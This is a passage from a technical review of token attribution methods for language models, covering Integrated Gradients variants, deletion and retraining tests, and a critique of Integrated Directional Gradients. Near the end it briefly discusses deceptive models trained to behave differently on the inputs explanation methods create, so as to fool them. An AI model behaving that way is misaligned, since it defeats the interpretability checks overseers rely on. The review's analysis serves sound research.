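Agreement is harder to satisfy. Madsen and colleagues define a token's input attribution as the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token, which is occlusion, but they compute the scores using IG with the mask embedding as the baseline. Their formula gives the path of one token and does not specify whether the others move at the same time. If the others stay fixed, the method is SIG without normalisation, and its scores equal the occlusion scores. If all the tokens move together, it is ordinary IG, and agreement can fail.

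For the function 2·x1·x2, for example, masking either variable or both lowers the output by 2. IG's scores, (1,1), give the correct drop for masking both variables but only half the drop for masking one. Occlusion's scores, (2,2), give the correct drop for masking one but twice the drop for masking both. No pair of scores is correct in all three cases. The best compromise is 4/3 for each variable, which is off by 2/3 every time. So when words interact, no list of word scores can exactly match the effect of every possible masking, even if the model was trained on masked text.

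### Whether the whole path is in distribution

Madsen and colleagues also say that IG's path from the mask to the real token consists of states the model was trained on, because tokens were replaced with masks countless times in training. That reason covers only the two ends of the path. Training replaces whole tokens, so at each position the model receives either the mask embedding or the word's embedding, never 40% of one plus 60% of the other.

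With two tokens, the possible inputs form a square. The inputs used in training are its corners, where both words are present, one is masked, or both are masked. IG follows the diagonal from "both masked" to "both present", and between those corners both tokens are blends of word and mask. A path that changes one token at a time follows the edges instead. It also passes through blends, but each token's score depends only on the corners at the two ends of its edge.

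This suggests that one could get valid scores from a diffusion model without integrating, by running it only on the corners, where each token is either masked or unmasked. Occlusion and the Shapley value need only these inputs. The exact Shapley value becomes impractical as the prompt grows, since n tokens can be masked in 2ⁿ ways, so one would have to estimate it by sampling orderings of the tokens.

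IG may still work better in such a model than in an autoregressive one, because the model has at least been trained on inputs like both endpoints of the IG path. The model might also respond smoothly to the blends between them, but the masking objective does not guarantee this.

### Moving the path into a hidden layer

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies IG to a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings. Its method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), can give separate scores for each layer and each step at which the model fills in its answer.

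At step t, the text consists of the prompt and a partly completed answer. DLIG runs the model on this text and records the activations a, the numbers that a chosen layer produces at all positions. It then masks the prompt, leaves the partial answer unchanged, and records the new activations a′. The path runs between the two:

DLIGₜ = (a − a′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂Fₜ(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂a dα

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Fₜ measures how strongly the model supports the answer tokens it has already filled in, using their log-probabilities. Summing the numbers at each position gives one score per token. The method is ordinary IG applied to the part of the network above the chosen layer, so it satisfies completeness, linearity and the other axioms.

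Both endpoints are activations that the model produces from the kind of input it saw in training. The points between them are still blends that may not correspond to any input, so moving the path into a hidden layer does not solve the out-of-distribution problem. It also makes the scores harder to interpret. By the middle layers, the vector at a word's position contains information from other words, so its score is no longer strictly a score for that word. Positions in the partial answer also receive part of the total, so the prompt's scores may not add up to the prompt's full effect.

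Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters adapted from GPT-2. Their experiments used 12 interpolation points and 64 filling-in steps. Their completeness check found errors below 1%, but it used 1,000 points and only 12 steps, so it does not show that the scores in their experiments are accurate.

The first task asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The model was heavily biased towards "yes", getting 90.8% of the same-sense pairs right but only 36.4% of the others. Aswal and Hudelot tested whether the model draws on the prompt at different depths when it answers "yes" and "no". The average depth, weighted by the size of the attributions, was layer 7.017 for "yes" and 7.014 for "no" in a network of 24 layers. The model did become confident earlier when it answered "yes". The similar average depths are evidence against a difference in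 depth as the explanation for the bias, although averages over the whole network could hide differences between individual layers.

In one example, the word is "channel" and one of the sentences mentions the English Channel. The word "France" has a negative score in the first layers and a positive one by the middle layers. Aswal and Hudelot interpret the negative score as early evidence that the sentences use "channel" in different senses, which the model later overrides. Alternatively, the score may change because the vector at that position has by then absorbed information from the rest of the prompt.

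The second task requires the model to follow chains of invented facts, such as "Every lorpus is a numpus", and choose between two conclusions. Some facts in the prompt are distractors. Aswal and Hudelot subtracted the attributions for the wrong conclusion from those for the right one, and measured how much of the positive support fell on the correct chain. The share was 15.0 percentage points above chance for 286 correct answers and 13.8 points above for 69 wrong answers, and the difference between the two was not significant. They conclude that the model finds the relevant facts even when it answers wrongly.

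Part of this result may come from the model matching the name of the correct conclusion, which is simpler than following the chain. The last fact in the correct chain names that conclusion, and the scores rise along the chain towards that fact. The comparison with randomly chosen facts used the same number of facts but did not control for whether they named the conclusion.

In the third task, the model fills in the middle sentence of a five-sentence story. Aswal and Hudelot correlated the total size of the context's attributions with how closely the new sentence matched the original. When the attribution target was the model's own partial sentence, the correlation over all steps was 0.013, though it grew in the later steps. When the target was the original sentence, the correlation was 0.197 and was present from the start. They suspect the second figure is inflated, because the original gets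 larger gradients if the model is already writing something close to it, whether or not the model relied on the context.

Using the model's own words as the target also has a drawback, because there may be nothing to explain early in the process. In the word-sense task, 93% of the examples had no attribution at the first step, and 22.3% of the measurements across the run were zero. Aswal and Hudelot had to leave out the zeros when they calculated the average depth, so the average describes the model only after it has begun to commit to an answer.

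## Whether deleting words is a sound test of an attribution

Most of the evidence about DIG, SIG and the choice of baseline comes from deletion tests. A large change in the prediction is supposed to show that the model relied on the deleted words, but the prediction could also change because the model can't handle text with gaps in it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found clear signs that heavy masking gives RoBERTa inputs it wasn't trained to handle. Models of its type usually learn from texts with 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, but a deletion test may mask any share up to 100%. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class. A model that treated these texts as containing no information would at least match that rule.

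### Planted shortcuts

One can avoid deletion altogether by building a model whose important words are no secret. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting artificial tokens in the training data:

1. Insert new tokens such as "#0" and "#1" at random places in copies of real texts, and let a simple rule on these tokens set the label. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
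2. Train a classifier on the mixture and test it on texts that all contain the shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7%.
3. Give the same texts to a classifier that saw only the original data. It got 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label.
4. Run each attribution method and count how many of the planted tokens it ranks at the top.

Three rules determine the labels. In the single-token rule, "#0" or "#1" decides the label by itself. In the context rule, that token decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens appear and the first one decides the label. The score is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token rule and the top two for the others.

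The table gives precision for BERT under the single-token, context and ordered-pair rules, in that order. The toxicity dataset consists of Wikipedia comments. All the methods explain the logit, and the LIME row uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
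| IG, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |

IG did badly here. Scoring each token by the length of its gradient, computed once at the real text, found the planted tokens almost every time, while the best version of IG averaged a precision of 0.65. Increasing the number of interpolation points from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With a zero baseline, IG had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings, so integrating along the path brought no improvement.

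The order reverses for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. On the LSTM, IG with a zero baseline averages 0.88 and the length of the gradient averages 0.61. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy.

The experiment is also relevant to the dispute about baselines. With BERT, the mask baseline beats the padding baseline in eight of the nine settings and is never worse than the zero baseline. Enguehard had found the same advantage over padding in deletion tests, whereas this experiment deletes no words.

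However, the two-token rules may be unfair to IG. In a text with "#0" before "#1", the label is 0, but the model might treat "#1" as evidence for label 1. A signed method could then correctly give "#1" a negative score and rank it near the bottom. Ranking by gradient length avoids this problem because a length is never negative. This doesn't explain IG's failures with the single-token rule, where a planted token should not count against its own label.

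### Masking words and retraining the model

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but object that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. They wanted a test for ordinary text, so they adapted ROAR ("remove and retrain") from computer vision.

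ROAR masks the words that an attribution method ranks highest in every text, trains a new model on the masked texts, and measures its performance. Because the new model is trained on masked texts, they are no longer out of distribution. If performance falls further than it does after masking random words, the attribution method found words that carry information about the label.

Redundant words can make a good attribution score poorly on this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely on "great" alone. If a method correctly identifies that word and it is masked, the retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead and perform as well as before. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask 10% of the tokens, retrain, recompute the attributions with the new model, and repeat until every token is masked. They call this Recursive ROAR.

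The final score compares two areas on a graph of performance against the share of tokens masked:

Score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance at 100% masking)

A score of 100% would mean that the first words masked contained everything useful. Zero means the method did no better than random masking, and a negative score means it did worse.

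Their version of IG used a zero baseline and 50 interpolation points. The datasets include hospital records (anemia and diabetes), sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other (SNLI), and artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts (bAbI). All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, gradient length | RoBERTa, gradient times input | RoBERTa, IG | LSTM, IG |
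| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 | 37.8 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | 25.9 |

With RoBERTa, IG is the best of the three methods on both sentiment datasets and SNLI. Gradient length is best on the other five, although the difference on anemia is well within the margin of error. Madsen and colleagues conclude that IG is rarely worth using, since it requires 50 gradients instead of one. On sentiment, their result conflicts with the shortcut experiment, in which gradient length was far ahead of IG. The two studies used different models (RoBERTa and BERT), and a word of praise may be harder to isolate than a planted token.

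Retraining solves the distribution problem by changing what the test measures. The words a method selected for the original model may be useless to the retrained one, which has learned to use different evidence. Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR evaluates a method on an architecture and a task, and cannot establish whether the explanations of one particular model are faithful. This limitation matters to anyone who has to explain a deployed classifier's decision, because the explanation must be faithful to that classifier.

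The masks can also leak the label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and a method ranks it highly there but not in negative reviews. After masking, any review that still contains "and" is negative. The retrained model can use this to perform better, which makes the attribution look worse than it is. On bAbI-3, where IG scored −27.9, performance rose slightly around 60% masking, so leakage may account for part of that score. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can never make a method look better than it is.

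### One model trained on masked text

The 2023 paper avoids retraining by including masked texts in fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays intact, and the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Madsen and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, and a statistical test on the model's internal activations generally detected nothing unusual about masked texts. They could then repeatedly mask tokens and recompute attributions on a single model.

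The scores below are the areas, in percent, between each method's curve and the random curve. An absolute version of a method ranks words by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign.

| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| IG, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
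| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Keeping the sign of the attribution scores matters more here than the choice between IG and occlusion. Signed IG does much better than absolute occlusion on both datasets, because deleting words in signed order leaves the words that oppose the correct answer, and these can make the model choose a wrong one. When both methods keep the sign, IG matches occlusion on bAbI-2 but does much worse on SST2.

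This test is sounder than deletion on an ordinary model, but its results apply to models trained this way and don't measure how well IG explains a RoBERTa classifier already fine-tuned in the usual way. Retraining has a similar limitation.

### Correcting for how much text remains

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also ignore differences within the group of selected words. As *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out, the scores treat all of those words as equally important. Soft versions of the two scores remove words at random instead, with probabilities that depend on the attributions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe how they work in a generative model:

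1. Express the attribution of each word i as a number sᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. For soft sufficiency (Soft-NS), keep the word's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise replace it with zeros. For soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), keep it with probability 1 − sᵢ.
3. Measure the distance D between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change.
4. Compare D with D₀, the distance that results from replacing every word with zeros.

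Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

Higher scores are better on both tests. The flaw is that the attributions also determine how many words are kept. Suppose method A gives four words the scores (0.64, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) and method B gives them (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Both methods rank the words the same way, but in the sufficiency test A keeps 0.76 words on average and B keeps 1.4, so B's altered text will usually be closer to the original.

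Huang and Chan fix this by choosing a target share π of words to keep and raising each method's scores to whatever power α meets the target:

(1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π, where n is the number of words

With a target of 0.35, B needs no change (α = 1) and A needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each score. A's scores become (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the same as B's, so the two methods now get the same result. The corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, use these adjusted scores. For π-Soft-NC, the probability of keeping a word is one minus its adjusted score, so π is the expected share of words removed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

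The next table shows the effect on sufficiency for IMDB reviews. The uncorrected scores are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last column averages the corrected scores for that model and Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. IG used 16 interpolation points.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
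| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.536 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.476 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.524 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.528 |
| Length of the gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.524 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.527 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.549 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.559 |

Before the correction, random numbers ranked second, ahead of IG, because they kept more than four times as many words. After the correction, they rank last with both models. Attention and Value Zeroing, which had the lowest uncorrected scores, now take the top two places. IG drops from third to sixth, but the four gradient-based methods in the middle have such similar scores that their order means little.

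Averaged over five datasets and both models, IG scored 0.481 on corrected sufficiency, close to the best score of 0.486 and clearly above the 0.396 for random scores. It had a smaller lead over random scores on corrected comprehensiveness, at 0.682 against 0.639. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, IG ranked third of eight on sufficiency but last on comprehensiveness, where its 0.366 was below the 0.377 for random scores.

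Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness with all three models, but Huang and Chan tuned it on the same scores. For each dataset and model, they chose how many layers it uses, while most of its competitors ran with default settings. With one of the two smaller models, it would also drop from first to fourth without BoolQ, a dataset where scores were several times higher than elsewhere.

The correction equalizes the amount of surviving text but does not solve the distribution problem. The test still replaces embeddings with zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the result may not resemble natural text.

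### Methods that resemble their tests

A deletion test can also favour methods that compute scores in much the same way as the test. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, show this for Input Marginalization, a form of occlusion that replaces a word with BERT's suggestions and averages the prediction over them. Its developers had reported that it outperformed ordinary occlusion on a deletion test that also filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions.

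Pham and colleagues ran that test and an ordinary one that deletes the words. Each cell gives the area under the curve of the model's confidence as words are removed, first for SST2 and then for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. Lower values are better.

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words using BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input Marginalization | 0.473 / 0.391 | 0.492 / 0.282 |
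| Occlusion, padding token | 0.437 / 0.280 | 0.497 / 0.324 |
| Occlusion, unknown-word token | 0.446 / 0.374 | 0.505 / 0.364 |
| Occlusion, word deleted | 0.424 / 0.251 | 0.507 / 0.333 |

When the test deletes words, occlusion by deletion is the best method and Input Marginalization is the worst. When the test replaces words, Input Marginalization is the best, and occlusion by deletion is the worst on SST2. Under retraining, the difference between the two methods mostly disappeared. Occlusion by deletion was significantly better when the test removed 10% of the words, but there was no significant difference at 20% or 30%.

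The same dependence appears in a linear model, which has no interactions and no meaningful out-of-distribution problem. For f = 3·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 5), setting x1 to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x2 to zero changes it by 5, so x2 looks more important. But adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for x1 and by 0.5 for x2, so x1 does.

IG with a zero baseline, gradient times input and occlusion all give the scores (3, 5), while the plain gradient gives (3, 1). In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, the first three methods are optimal when a deletion test replaces features with zeros, and the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds noise. They also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted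 features.

This objection applies to SIG because its word scores are occlusion scores. It also applies to the search for a masking order in the 2023 experiment, which directly optimises the test result. It applies less to IG, which divides up the effect of replacing all the words at once. When words interact, IG can therefore score poorly on a deletion test even if its attributions are correct by its own definition.

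### Removal effects as part of faithfulness

Defenders of deletion tests can reply that the tests resemble occlusion for good reason. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define the influence of a piece of text as the effect of removing it. On this definition, occlusion does best because it measures the right thing, so its success is no objection to the tests.

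Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own method, AT2, follows the definition closely. It learns how much weight to give each of a model's attention heads by predicting the effects of random removals, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, it needs little computation to explain new answers. AT2 outperformed a baseline that used the length of the gradient, but they did not test IG. Since both the training and the evaluation use removals, the result shows that AT2 predicts the effects of removals well, which was their aim.

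A more demanding test than removing the top words is to remove many random sets of words and check whether the summed scores of the remaining words rank the outcomes correctly. The result is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is perfect. Over the four possible inputs to x1 + x2, IG's scores of (1, 1) achieve 1. For 2·x1·x2, the same scores wrongly imply that one variable alone is better than none, and the correlation is 0.82. No other pair of scores does better, so a correlation below 1 can be due to an interaction as well as a poor method.

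I find the reply convincing when the kind of removal is specified, but Pham and colleagues' results show that "removing a word" can mean several things.

 

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove a prompt token by averaging over every token that could stand in its place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt:

Score of a token = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unspecified)]

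A word that the rest of the text makes obvious then gets a score near zero. In "hot air balloons", for example, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so Input Marginalization, which works on the same principle, almost always replaces "hot" with itself and finds no effect. Pham and colleagues regard this as a failure because the score stays near zero however much the classifier relies on the word. The score is a sensible measure of what "hot" adds to the rest of the sentence, but it gives the wrong answer about whether the classifier uses the word.

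## Integrated Directional Gradients: scores for groups of words

No pair of word scores can reproduce how the product function 2·x1·x2 responds to every deletion, because part of the effect comes from the two words together. Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) scores phrases as well as single words. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) proposed it to show how a classifier handles combinations such as negation. It takes about as much computation as IG and outputs a tree in which every phrase has its own score.

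But IDG computes these numbers from first-order gradients on IG's straight line, and a short calculation shows that they do not measure interactions.

### Which groups to score

Sikdar and colleagues start with the problem of assigning an importance v(S) to every group S in a family M of meaningful groups, given a model F, an input x and a baseline x′. The family has to be small because a text of n words has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, and most of them, such as "but" with "funny", don't form a phrase.

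For text, Integrated Directional Gradients uses groups from a constituency parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, and finally single words. If we count the full stop as a word, "Frenetic but not really funny." has 63 possible groups, of which 11 are in its tree.

The tree is based on grammar and doesn't depend on the model, so a classifier that ignored word order would get the same groups as one that used it. According to the code page by Sikdar and colleagues, the user supplies the tree as an input. The SST dataset includes trees for its sentences, and a separate parser produced those for the Yelp and IMDB reviews. Words in different branches also have no group that contains only them. "Frenetic" and "funny" appear together only in groups of five words or more, and in the fact-checking example about Rodney, no group consists of just the name in the claim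 and the name in the evidence.

Other methods already scored phrases. The one in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) builds its own hierarchy by dividing the text where the interaction between the parts is weakest. Sikdar and colleagues argue for IDG on the basis of eight axioms:

1. Non-negativity: no group has a negative importance.
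2. Normality: the empty group has an importance of 0.
3. Monotonicity: adding words to a group never lowers its importance.
4. Superadditivity: two groups with no words in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate importances.
5. Sensitivity (a): if input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, every group with that feature has an importance above 0.
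6. Sensitivity (b): a feature that never affects the output has an importance of 0 and adds nothing to any group.
7. Symmetry preservation: two features add the same amount to any group if swapping them never changes the output, they occupy equivalent places in the tree, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.
8. Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same importances.

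The first four axioms come from cooperative game theory, where a characteristic function assigns a value to each coalition of players. Ballestero Ribó's master's thesis, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (2025), explains that importance in these axioms represents the amount of information the model uses from a group, so it cannot be negative and cannot shrink as the group grows. The last four adapt the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues.

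Superadditivity is a strange requirement for text because words are often redundant. In the function min(1, x1 + x2), where either of two words of praise is enough, each word alone raises the output by 1, and so do both together. If each word scores 1, superadditivity requires the pair to score at least 2, so a method that satisfies it cannot give a score of 1 to each word and to the pair.

### How IDG computes a score

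The calculation has five steps:

1. Form the difference vector z_S, which contains xᵢ − x′ᵢ for every feature i in the group S and 0 for every other feature.
2. Divide z_S by its length ‖z_S‖ to get a direction of length 1.
3. Average the slope of the output in that direction along IG's straight line:

   IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + α(x − x′)) · (z_S / ‖z_S‖) dα

4. Take the absolute value and divide it by the total over all groups. The result is the group's dividend:

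   d(S) = |IDG(S)| / Σ |IDG(T)|, where the sum is over all groups T in M

5. Add up the dividends of the group and of every smaller group inside it:

   v(S) = Σ d(T), where the sum is over all T in M that are contained in S

F is the model's output for the class it predicted. Colour shows the sign of IDG(S), which step 4 discards. Green marks phrases that support the predicted class, and magenta marks phrases that oppose it. Every group uses the same gradients, so the model needs to run only m + 1 times for m interpolation points.

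The dividend is meant to measure what a group of words contributes beyond its parts. If "not really funny" matters as a phrase, it should have a sizeable dividend, and its importance should exceed the combined importance of "not" and "really funny".

Sikdar and colleagues print the whole tree for their example sentence. The model splits "Frenetic" into three tokens, with importances of 0.112, 0.080 and 0.076. The other scores are 0.137 for "but", 0.165 for "not", 0.099 for "really", 0.189 for "funny" and 0.138 for the full stop. The larger groups are as follows:

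| Group | Importance | Sum of its immediate parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frenetic | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| Frenetic but | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| really funny | 0.289 | 0.288 |
| not really funny | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Frenetic but not really funny | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| The whole sentence | 1.000 | 0.999 |

No group's score differs from the sum of its parts' scores by more than 0.001, which rounding could explain. So by IDG's measure, this sentence has practically no interactions, although it is the paper's main example of them. A film review in the appendix also has practically none. Its first sentence has an importance of 0.325, exactly the sum of the scores of its 14 words and punctuation marks.

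### What the formula measures

Multiplying out step 3 shows where the scores come from. For each feature in the group, the integral contains the average gradient times the distance from the baseline, and this product is the feature's IG score. Therefore:

IDG(S) = (sum of the IG scores in S) / ‖z_S‖

Anyone who has the IG scores, the input and the baseline can compute every IDG score without running the model again. The IDG formula has no term for how one word's effect changes when another word is present.

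For the toy functions at the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the groups are x1, x2 and the pair. The sum function has IG scores of (1,1), so each single variable has an IDG of 1 and the pair has 2/√2 ≈ 1.414. Dividing by the total, 3.414, gives dividends of 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414. The product function has the same IG scores and therefore the same dividends. The table adds three more functions and compares the pair's dividend with the interaction computed from four outputs.

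| Function | IG scores | Dividends of x1 and x2 | Dividend of the pair | Actual interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | 0.293, 0.293 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 2·x1·x2 | (1, 1) | 0.293, 0.293 | 0.414 | 2 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.293, 0.293 | 0.414 | −1 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 0.586, 0 | 0.414 | 0 |
| x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The pair gets 0.414 whether the variables work independently, depend on each other or duplicate each other. When two variables are equally far from their baselines, the pair's dividend is √2 − 1 for any model, unless their IG scores have opposite signs, as in x1 − x2, which also has no interaction.

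The word "dividend" comes from game theory, where the economist John Harsanyi used it for the part of a coalition's worth that remains after subtracting the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) calls the same subtraction the Möbius transform. For a pair, the result is the interaction in the last column of the table. IDG never subtracts the smaller groups, so its dividends are not dividends in Harsanyi's sense.

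The pair's dividend is large in the toy functions, where each word is a single number, but the phrases' dividends are almost zero in the published trees. This is because Sikdar and colleagues build their groups from the individual numbers in the embeddings, 768 for each token. The eight tokens of "Frenetic but not really funny." contribute 6,144 numbers, and each number is a group with its own dividend. Only 14 groups contain more than one number: the eight tokens, the word "Frenetic" and five phrases.

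Because IDG divides by ‖z_S‖, the scores of these larger groups are too small to make up for how few of them there are. Suppose the averaged gradient is equally large in all 768 numbers of a token, and the token's difference vector points in the same direction as the gradient. The token's IDG is then √768, or about 28, times that of one number, while the IDGs of its 768 numbers add up to 768 times as much. The token's own dividend is therefore 3.6% of their combined dividends. Without perfect alignment, the share is usually much smaller.

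Nearly all of a word's importance is therefore the sum of the dividends of the individual numbers in its embedding. For a group of one number, dividing by ‖z_S‖ cancels the distance from the baseline and leaves the size of the average gradient. A word's importance is close to its share of the averaged gradient, with absolute values summed over the word's numbers. It does not summarize the word's IG score, which depends on both the distance and the sign.

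Sums of absolute values grow with the number of things added. "Frenetic" is the most important word in the example, at 0.269, but none of its three tokens scores as high as "but", "not" or "funny". It ranks first because it has three pieces. Whole sentences show the same pattern in the film review from the appendix:

| Sentence | Words and punctuation marks | Share of the review's length | Importance |
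| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apart from Helena Bonham Carter, there is nothing worthy about this movie. | 14 | 33% | 0.325 |
| And the surprise ending?! | 6 | 14% | 0.107 |
| The thought of a sequel is even more annoying. | 10 | 23% | 0.204 |
| Save your money, wait for the video and ignore that too. | 13 | 30% | 0.364 |

Ballestero Ribó also notes that IDG inflates the scores of longer spans.

### A word that does nothing

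IDG also violates one of the eight axioms, Sensitivity (b), on the function x1 in the toy table. The function doesn't depend on x2, so the axiom requires the pair {x1, x2} to have the same importance as x1 alone. But IDG gives v({x1}) = 0.586 and v({x1, x2}) = 1, so adding x2 raises the importance by 0.414.

Sikdar and colleagues give a proof that IDG satisfies this axiom in Lemma 2 of their appendix. The proof correctly starts from the fact that the output's derivative with respect to the useless feature is zero, but then concludes that the slope in the direction of a group S equals the slope in the direction of S′, the same group without that feature. These slopes can differ because removing the feature changes the length of the difference vector. For x1 alone the vector is (1,0), with length 1, and for the pair it is (1,1), with length √2. The gradient is (1,0), so the slope is 1 for x1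 alone and 0.707 for the pair.

The proof contains a second mistake, which would remain even if the first were corrected. The proof assumes that showing IDG(S) = IDG(S′) is enough. But v(S) includes everything in v(S′) plus the dividend of S, so the two importances can be equal only if that dividend is zero. Without the division by length, the dividends for the function x1 become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and adding x2 still raises the importance from 0.5 to 1.

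No one seems to have pointed out either mistake. Ballestero Ribó repeats the argument in his own proof of the axiom, and the survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) restates IDG's formulas without testing them.

Harsanyi's subtraction would repair Sensitivity (b), but it would conflict with other axioms. For the capped function it gives the pair a dividend of −1, and negative dividends can break superadditivity. In the published trees the violation of Sensitivity (b) is probably tiny, since a phrase's own dividend is at most about 0.001. But dividends this small are also a problem, because they were supposed to contain the interactions.

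### Linearity and the comparison with other methods

Sikdar and colleagues compare IDG with five other methods on 11 properties and report that it satisfies all of them except linearity. They dropped linearity because they found the results more intuitive when the importance of the whole text is always 1. They also cite game theorists who see linearity as a mathematical convenience that makes a solution unique, and critics who think that forcing uniqueness in this way limits the kinds of models one can explain.

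These are fair objections to using linearity as an argument for uniqueness, but linearity and the null feature axiom together also guarantee that main effects do not contribute to a pair's score. Under the null feature axiom, defined by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, a group that includes a feature with no effect has zero interaction. By linearity, the pair's score for x1 + x2 must be its score for x1 plus its score for x2, and both are zero because one feature has no effect in each case. IDG satisfies neither axiom and gives the pair a score of 0.414.

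Step 4 would break linearity even if the total were not fixed at 1, because it takes absolute values. The functions x1 and −x1 cancel when added, but their absolute values do not.

Because the total is fixed, IDG's scores don't show how much a text changes the model's output. IDG gives 2·x1·x2 and 200·x1·x2 the same scores, and a text that barely moves the prediction gets the same total as one that determines it. In IG, completeness means that the scores add up to the change in the output. Sikdar and colleagues still list completeness among IDG's properties, though they acknowledge that it holds trivially.

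Sikdar and colleagues also credit IDG, and none of the other five methods, with "in distribution evaluations", but IDG does not keep the model's inputs in distribution. They object that the other methods replace words with zeros or padding. Yet IDG computes its gradients on the same line as IG, and according to Ballestero Ribó, that line starts from a zero baseline in Sikdar and colleagues' experiments. The interpolation points on it are blended embeddings, which Sanyal and Ren consider unrepresentative of text. IDG does avoid deleting words one group at a time, which may be what Sikdar and colleagues mean.

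They rely on this claim again when they discuss deceptive models, which are trained to behave differently on the unusual inputs that explanation methods create. They say that IDG does not evaluate such inputs, though they accept that adversarial training could probably fool it anyway. But IDG does evaluate them, so it has no special protection against deceptive models.

### Chosen examples of negation

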